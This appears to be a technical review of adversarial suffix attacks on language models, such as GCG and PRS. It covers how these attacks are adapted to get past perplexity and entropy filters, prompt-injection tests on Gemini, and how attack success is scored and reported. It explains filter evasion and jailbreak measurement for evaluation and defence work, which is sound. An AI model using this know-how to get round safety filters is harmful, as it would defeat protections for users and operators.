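Suppose each first token occurs a million times. A pair that occurs 5,000 times contributes a factor of about 200, and a pair that never occurs contributes about a million. A stretch with six of the common pairs and one unseen pair has a perplexity of about 700, while seven unseen pairs have a perplexity of about a million. The limit is 38,276, which lets 99.9% of ordinary text through, so the filter catches a run of unrelated tokens but not one odd name.

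The score is the same whichever chat model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pair of tokens raised it. But it depends on the text used to build the table and on the Llama 2 tokenizer. The filter rejected 0.3% of 300 requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 68.7% in Finnish. Boreiko and colleagues call the rates relatively low for most of the languages with simpler word forms, but a service with German customers couldn't use this filter as it stands.

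The tests covered five attacks, each adapted to the limit, on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. PRS, the strongest attack, combines a handwritten template with a string found by random search. The percentages are averages over the ten models.

| Attack | Designed to be fluent | Success without the limit | Success when adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
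| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

(This AutoDAN recombines candidate prompts over many rounds and is a different method from the left-to-right one.)

The filter cut the success of GCG and PRS, the two strongest attacks, to practically zero when they were not adapted to it, so a static test would have shown a near-perfect defence. Once adapted, both lost only a few points and still beat the attacks designed to be fluent. GCG's average covers a wide range, from 0% on the smallest Llama model to 60% on Vicuna.

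The attacks all had to meet the same limit, but they can still differ in fluency. The limit is lenient and checks only neighbouring pairs, so a string can pass it and still be nonsense to a reader. The results show that adapted GCG can get past this filter, but not that it can write good English. Under a stricter limit, which only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS struggled to succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama 2 7B. For a service with a million ordinary prompts, the stricter limit would raise the number of false alarms from 1,000 to roughly 50,000.

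### Whether making attacks expensive counts

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to a windowed filter that uses the chat model's own perplexity, as in the 2023 test. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with either this filter or the bigram one. But getting past this filter took about 4.5 times as much computation as getting past the bigram filter, and about seven times as much as attacking with no filter.

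They argue that this extra computation creates a false sense of security, because testers on a fixed budget may give up before the search succeeds and then report that the filter worked. They make the same criticism of the 2023 result from Jain and colleagues, although Jonas Geiping co-wrote both papers. Jain and colleagues had argued that computation is a major constraint on a realistic attacker, so a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs is worth having.

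A sevenfold increase is probably too small for the filter to deter many people with something to gain. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful trigger against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. Seven times that is still under $70, though the comparison is rough because the attacks and models differ.

### Looking for a lasting change

Fluent suffixes may still leave a trace in the model's uncertainty, which the detector in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* measures as next-token entropy:

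H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, it is 6.91. Entropy depends only on the model's prediction, whereas perplexity also depends on which token comes next. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reason that a search needs places where many tokens are plausible, so that it can choose among them without making the text less fluent.

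The detector works in four steps:

1. It calculates the entropy at each token of the operator's fixed instructions. It takes the median as the normal level and the typical distance from the median as the normal spread.
2. For each token of the user's message, it subtracts the normal level from the entropy and divides by the normal spread. Call the result Z.
3. It adds Z to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, it resets it to zero.
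4. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Its estimate of where the suffix starts is the token after the last zero.

Here is an invented example with a normal level of 2, a normal spread of 1 and a threshold of 4:

| Token | Ordinary text: entropy | Ordinary text: running sum | Suffix: entropy | Suffix: running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
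| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 4.1 (alarm) |

The ordinary text has the highest single entropy value, but its sum soon returns to zero. The suffix sets off the alarm because its entropy stays above normal, even though it never rises as high.

### How well the detector works

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 harmful requests with optimised suffixes from five attacks, including 200 from GCG. They compared these with 1,012 ordinary prompts, half of them multilingual questions, whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. This matching deliberately made whole-prompt perplexity useless for telling the two sets apart, and its AUROC was 0.46 to 0.51 across six models, where 0.5 is chance.

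On Llama 2 7B, the new detector had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.82. The best windowed filter had 0.77 and 0.74. F1 counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + false alarms)

If half the prompts in a test set are attacks, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.67. The windowed filter scored only a little higher than that, so the new detector's lead is more substantial than it looks from the two scores.

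Of the prompts that the new detector flagged, 79.6% were attacks on which it fired inside the suffix, and 20.5% were ordinary prompts. It never fired before a suffix began. For windowed filters, the share of flagged prompts that were attacks detected inside the suffix was 17% to 46%. Together with the F1 score, the new detector's shares imply that it caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the ordinary prompts. That false alarm rate is far too high for a filter that refuses every prompt it flags, although the researchers had picked unusually difficult ordinary prompts.

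The comparison of locations is somewhat unfair to windowed filters. If a window starts just before the suffix and ends inside it, the alarm doesn't count as inside the suffix, even though it would lead a reviewer to almost the right place. Up to 38% of the windowed alarms were of this kind.

The improvement seems to come more from the running sum than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same running sum to each token's negative log-probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, F1 rose to 0.87 and AUROC to 0.92. They kept entropy because the operator's instructions give it a natural baseline. An operator who already has a perplexity filter could therefore improve it a lot by changing how it combines the values for individual tokens.

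### Whether anyone attacked the detector itself

None of the attacks in the test set came from a search that included this detector, although some were adapted to other defences. Some of the GCG suffixes came from searches that were also optimised to get past LLaMA Guard, a Meta model that classifies harmful content, and several of the other attacks were designed to have low perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to keep entropy shifts small. If their reasoning about plausible tokens is right, doing so should make the attacks somewhat less effective, but they don't measure by how much.

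In a milder test, the researchers set the threshold using all but one of the attack methods, then tested the detector on the one left out. At the main setting, its average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. These scores are lower partly because each test had far fewer attacks than ordinary prompts. The two had similar AUROC. The detector's lead in F1 therefore depends on setting the threshold with examples of the attacks it will face, which an operator can't count on having. The detector was also built for suffixes, and the researchers leave prefixes and text hidden in fetched documents to future work.

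### Perplexity as one signal among several

A fast detector can be used to select prompts for a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, by sending a prompt to LLaMA Guard only if its running sum was high enough. This avoided 42% of the calls to LLaMA Guard, each of which took about half a second. The share of flags that were correct rose from 77% to 81%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, or about 20 more missed attacks. A windowed perplexity filter used the same way avoided only 18% of the calls.

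This arrangement saves time but can't catch anything that LLaMA Guard would miss. A prompt that passes the first detector skips the second, so an attack gets through if it evades either one. Flagging a prompt when either detector flags it would catch more attacks, but it would also combine their false alarms and require both checks on every prompt.

A perplexity filter helps most when paired with a detector that has a different weakness. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, optimised suffixes hid harmful requests from a detector that reads activations, but a windowed perplexity filter caught nearly all of the same prompts. Those attacks were not adaptive, but people reuse published strings, and a perplexity filter can block these with little compute.

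A perplexity filter adds less protection when training has already made the model resistant to the same attacks. Such a filter is best at catching strings of random tokens, and training made Gemini 2.5 much more resistant to these. Beam Search's best success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in the email tests and from 98.6% to zero in the calendar tests, so a filter could stop few additional attacks of this kind. TAP's readable triggers still succeeded in 53.6% of email tests and 94.6% of calendar tests.

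Shi and colleagues reduced the calendar figure to 6.2% by following the fetched text with a warning not to reveal private information. The same warning had limited TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the special training, so most of the reduction probably came from the warning. Such a warning may be impractical in a real product, because users sometimes want an assistant to share their private data.

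The most effective defence in their adaptive tests on Gemini 2.0 was a separate model that received only the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, not the suspicious text, and checked whether the action made sense. No trigger succeeded more than 3% of the time. This check catches an assistant that tries to send an email when the user asked for a summary. It is likely to fail if the user asks the assistant to forward some emails and a hidden instruction changes the address. If that instruction is a plain English sentence, a perplexity filter won't catch it either.

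## Measuring whether a prompt works

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as a success. In one 2025 experiment, strings that succeeded 93% of the time under one common rule succeeded 63% of the time under another. The rate also means little unless it is compared with the rate for the same requests without the string, because some models would have complied anyway.

### How the rules disagree

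Suppose an online shop tells its chatbot never to promise refunds, and a tester looks for a string that makes the chatbot write "Yes, you can have a refund." The table shows how three scoring rules would treat four invented replies.

| Reply | Exact target text | No refusal phrase | A person's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can have a refund. Sorry, I mean that you can't." | Success | Failure | Failure |
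| "Certainly, your money is on its way." | Failure | Success | Success |
| "Alas, good sir, thy coin is spent." | Failure | Success | Failure |
| "Hello! We have approved your refund." | Failure | Failure | Success |

One widely used list of refusal phrases includes "Hello!". Many testers now replace phrase lists with a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply complies. A judge model can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it also makes mistakes.

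### Exact target text

Checking for the exact target string requires no judgement, so it suits targets such as a preset number or web address. Zou and colleagues used this rule for half of AdvBench, where the goal is to make a model reproduce one of 500 strings of 3 to 44 tokens. The other half consists of requests, and they counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success.

The exact rule misses replies that mean the same thing in other words. It can also count a reply as a success even if the model then withdraws it. Geiping and colleagues found a string that made Llama 2 swear at the user every time, but in the printed example the model then apologised and said it couldn't comply. Whether the apology matters depends on the purpose of the attack. It makes no difference if another program has already acted on the first line of the reply.

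Sometimes the target text is chosen only to produce some other effect. In another experiment, the same researchers wanted to waste an operator's computing power with very long replies, so they set the target to "Hello There" repeated 24 times. Llama 2's replies soon turned into gibberish, but they averaged 6,019 tokens, compared with 128 normally. Comparing those replies with the target would understate the attack's success. Reply length is a better measure because it is what costs the operator money.

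### Refusal phrases and Shakespeare

A request for advice has no single correct answer, so much of the work on GCG counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, print the list from the 2023 GCG work, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "OpenAI" and "illegal". This method counts gibberish as a success, but not a reply that fully complies and mentions that something is illegal.

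A search can also exploit gaps in such a list. Geiping and colleagues searched for prompts that made a set of refusal messages unlikely. Llama 2 still refused, but in Shakespearean English, with replies such as "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote". None of the listed messages was likely in that style, so the search had met its goal. A tester who scored the replies with the same list would have counted these refusals as successes. The scoring rule should therefore be independent of what the search optimised.

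Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models, using AdvBench requests and a set of coding requests. They scored the replies with both the phrase rule and a judge to measure how much the results differed.

| Model | Requests | No refusal phrase | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
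| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | – | 12.3% |

The phrase rule gave rates 17 to 31 points higher than the judge did. The choice of rule can also affect which search method looks better. A modified GCG raised the phrase-rule rate on Llama from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the judge's rate hardly changed.

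The dashes are there because the phrase rule didn't work on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. That thinking rarely contained a stock refusal, so the rule would have counted almost everything as a success.

The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o was right, since nobody checked its verdicts against human labels. But the phrase rule does seem to give higher success rates than judge models in general. *PandaGuard* (2025), a comparison of many attacks and defences, also reports this difference consistently, and its judge models differed from one another too.

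### How far to trust a judge model

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal tested judge models against human labels. They attacked four open models with GCG and several other methods, and used the judge from a benchmark called StrongREJECT to pick out replies that looked harmful. People then graded 6,642 of these replies and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% for the harmful replies, but it also says that the counts fall from the least to the most harmful grade, which rules that out.)

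The researchers next tried four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge had an AUROC of 0.64 for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search.

The title slightly overstates the result. One judge had already marked every reply in the test as a success, rightly or wrongly, so the test excluded the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The result shows that judges are bad at classifying doubtful cases, which may be a small share of all replies.

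Doubtful cases matter most when an attack makes many attempts. One method in the study, Best-of-N, changes a request at random up to 10,000 times and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly counts one refusal in a thousand as a success, 10,000 refusals will produce about ten false successes on average, and almost certainly at least one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for such errors and the lowest afterwards.

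They made the correction by multiplying the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. This can go too far, because it ignores successes that the judge missed. A fuller version is

corrected rate = f × c + (1 − f) × m

where f is the share of replies the judge flags, c is the share of flagged replies that are real successes, and m is the share of unflagged replies that are real successes. Suppose a judge flags 60% of replies, people confirm 40% of those, and they find successes in 10% of the rest. The corrected rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 28%. Without the second term, it would be 24%. Testers therefore need people to label a sample of unflagged replies as well, which the Munich and Montreal researchers considered too expensive.

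Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the replies increased a judge's miss rate for harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. A prompt's measured success rate may therefore be low because the judge missed harmful replies.

Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. For some requests in the 2026 study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Collecting several flagged replies for each request, instead of stopping at the first, worked better in that study. If each flag had a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, five flags would give a 71% chance of at least one real success. But the flags may not be independent, because a judge may misread all five replies for the same reason.

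### What human graders are asked

Human grading is the usual standard for checking the other rules, but graders also need a definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had graders use a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted "partial compliance" and above as harmful. Raising that threshold by one grade would lower every success rate.

The graders were also told to judge the model's willingness, not its accuracy, so instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful. That is reasonable for testing whether a string overcomes a model's refusals, but measuring how much harm someone could do with the answers would need graders who can tell whether the answers are correct.

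Agreement can be high when the instructions are clear. When the researchers checked 90 of the hired graders' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The graders saw the original request and the reply but not the optimised string, which is sensible for judge models too. It also helps if graders don't know which replies came from a control.

### Controls

A high rate under a good rule still doesn't show that the string was responsible. The tester should score these comparisons in the same way:

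| What the model reads | What it means if the rate is just as high |
|---|---|
| The request alone | The model would have complied anyway |
| The request with random tokens, as many as in the string | Any extra text is enough |
| The request with the string's tokens shuffled | The tokens may matter, but their order doesn't |

How often a model gives harmful answers can depend heavily on the requests themselves. In tests by Meade and colleagues, Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 8% of AdvBench requests without an optimised string, and to 35% of those in another collection. They therefore report the difference between the rates with and without the string. They also set negative differences to zero, which slightly overstates the effect of weak strings because it removes chance decreases but keeps chance increases.

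It also helps to test a finished string both before and after the request, as Eddoubi and colleagues did, to separate the effect of its position from that of the search. If the tester pastes the string as text, it has to split into the same tokens as it did in the search.

Testing the string on held-out requests, which the search never used, shows whether it does more than fit its own examples. Zou and colleagues optimised one string on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. Success fell only from 100% to 98% on Vicuna and from 88% to 84% on Llama 2. But 25 of AdvBench's original requests contain the word "bomb", so some of the new requests were probably close to the old ones. Meade and colleagues chose a more varied set and added four other collections. On models that were already vulnerable, the strings still worked on many of the new requests, though noticeably less often in one collection.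 The requests were all of similar length, so it is unclear how well the strings would work on longer ones.

Repeated sampling matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no success in 50 independent replies, the number Geiping and colleagues used, is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 5.8%, so a string that fails all 50 times could still have a true success rate of about 6%. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 adds little, since the model should give the same reply.

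The replies also need to be long enough to show whether the model later reverses its initial answer. Meade and colleagues cut them off at 64 tokens, which could miss such reversals.

Finally, the tester should run the search several times. Meade and colleagues ran three searches for each model or group of models. When they optimised strings on the two smaller Llama 2 chat models together, two of the three strings produced no harmful replies, even on the requests used in the search. Someone who ran only one search could have concluded that no working string exists. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that some successful strings work on far more new requests than others. A tester who keeps the best of ten strings should therefore measure its success on requests that were not used to choose it.

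### Transfer to other models

The 2023 GCG work led to a belief that a string found on one model would work on almost any other. In their introduction, Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude 2, using strings optimised on smaller open models. Their detailed results, for 388 requests that the search hadn't used, are less uniform:

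| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request with the best single GCG string | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures count a request as a success if any of four strings works, one of which is the other three joined together. This fairly measures what a persistent attacker can do, but not how often a single string works. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt, so each request had up to 32 chances. If those chances were equal and independent, a success rate of 3.3% per reply would be enough to reach 66% per request.

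These results are mainly of historical interest because the GPT models were versions from March 2023. The strings did transfer, but the 84% figure can't be taken as typical even of that year's models.

Meade and colleagues tested transfer more widely the following year, on 13 open models with Llama Guard as the judge. Strings made with the 2023 method worked to some extent on two models they weren't optimised on, MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, they added nothing on average. Strings didn't even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

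The resistant models had all been trained on preferences, meaning their developers rewarded better answers over worse ones. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much easier to attack, even when they refused most harmful requests in ordinary use. The developers also differed in other ways, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

The two studies are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't find transferable strings reliably, not that such strings don't exist.

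### Strings that identify one model

*TRAP* shows how specific to one model a string can be when that is the goal of the search. The prompt asks for a random four-digit number, and the string makes one model answer with a number chosen in advance. In tests of 100 strings per model, this worked 95.2% of the time on Llama 2 7B, 97.0% on Vicuna 7B and 100% on Guanaco 7B. Other models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, gave the chosen number at most 0.2% of the time. Strings that worked on a 7B model never produced the chosen number on the 13B model from the same family.

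To prevent transfer, the researchers optimised each string on a single model and for 1,500 rounds, three times as many as in the 2023 work, where transfer had begun to decline as the search went on. They also banned digits and 445 words related to numbers. Without the ban, a string for 314 might contain "thirty-one" or "XIV", which another model could respond to.

The ban on hints explains only part of the result. Other models gave the chosen number in 0.13% of their replies to Llama 2's strings with the ban and 3.8% without it, so the strings rarely worked on other models even when they could contain hints. Optimising on two models together had a larger effect, producing strings that worked 84.8% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 81.8% on Guanaco 7B.

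Prompts with less exact targets probably also transfer more easily to a second model, because more responses count as a success. A string optimised to produce a four-digit number has to produce one answer out of 10,000. A jailbreak only has to get the model to start complying, and the garbled prompts that transferred from Vicuna to GPT-4 only had to convey the gist of an instruction.

An optimised string doesn't always get the intended response, even from the model it was made for. Some changes to the operator's instructions made the *TRAP* strings much less reliable on Llama 2, so a string that works on a bare model may fail in a product built on that model.

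### Shared benchmarks

Benchmarks make tests easier to compare by giving every tester the same requests and often the same scoring method. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, sorted by subject and type, and a judge based on Llama 2 13B. StrongREJECT provides a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1, and testers often count anything above 0.5 as a success. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, so it can also show whether a defence makes the model refuse too many harmless requests.

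Success rates measured on the same requests still aren't comparable if the judges differ. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compares the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on about 5.3 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. The gap between their success rates varied substantially by model and by attack, so no fixed adjustment can convert one judge's rate into the other's.

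Dropping the requests that judges find hardest helps somewhat, but the judges still make many errors. The researchers in Munich and Montreal kept 41 of 100 HarmBench requests, which raised the judges' average accuracy from under 60% to 70%. They chose those requests by accuracy on the same data, so the improvement may be smaller on new replies.

### Recent models and reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the most recent model in these results with a measured GCG success rate. Tan and colleagues measured rates of 4.0% on AdvBench and 12.3% on coding requests. They attribute the model's much lower rates than those of the two smaller models to its size, and suggest that the coding rate is higher because a reasoning model has more trouble spotting harmful intent in a coding request.

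Their experiment can't separate the possible causes. The three models come from three developers and differ in training as well as size, and only the largest is a reasoning model. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, since Geiping and colleagues had already found a refund string that scored 41% on the Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights. A better test of reasoning would be to attack the same model with its reasoning on and off, and report whether the judge read the reasoning, the final answer or both.

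The search was also small, with 100 swaps tested in each of 200 rounds (20,000 in total), while Zou and colleagues tested 512 in each of 500 rounds (256,000). A search nearly 13 times as large might have found better strings, so 4.0% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how vulnerable the model is.

Google DeepMind's random-token search almost completely stopped working on the specially trained Gemini 2.5, which somewhat supports the idea that newer models resist this kind of string. But that search wasn't GCG, and the attacks were placed in text the model fetched rather than added after a user's request.

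None of these figures comes from a model released in 2026, so they don't show how the newest models would fare. Outsiders can test whether strings optimised on other models transfer to a commercial model whose weights are secret. If those strings fail, a string optimised on the commercial model itself might still work, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to the weights, can test that.

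### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret a success rate or repeat the test. The examples are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, operator's instructions and sampling settings | Release of 3 May, default instructions, temperature 0.7 |
| Access | What the search could use, and what the final test used | Weights for the search, text only for the test |
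| Compute | Swaps per round, rounds and number of searches, including failures | 512 swaps for 500 rounds; ten searches, six of which found a working string |
| Scoring rule | The rule or judge version, reply length, number of replies and results of the controls | Exact four-digit number within 64 tokens; 43 of 50 replies with the string, 0 of 50 without |
| Perplexity | The value, the scoring model and the stretch of text measured | 4,100 for the string alone, under GPT-2 Large |
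| Defences in place | Each defence, its settings and whether the search took it into account | Ten-token perplexity filter with a 1% false positive rate, not included in the search |
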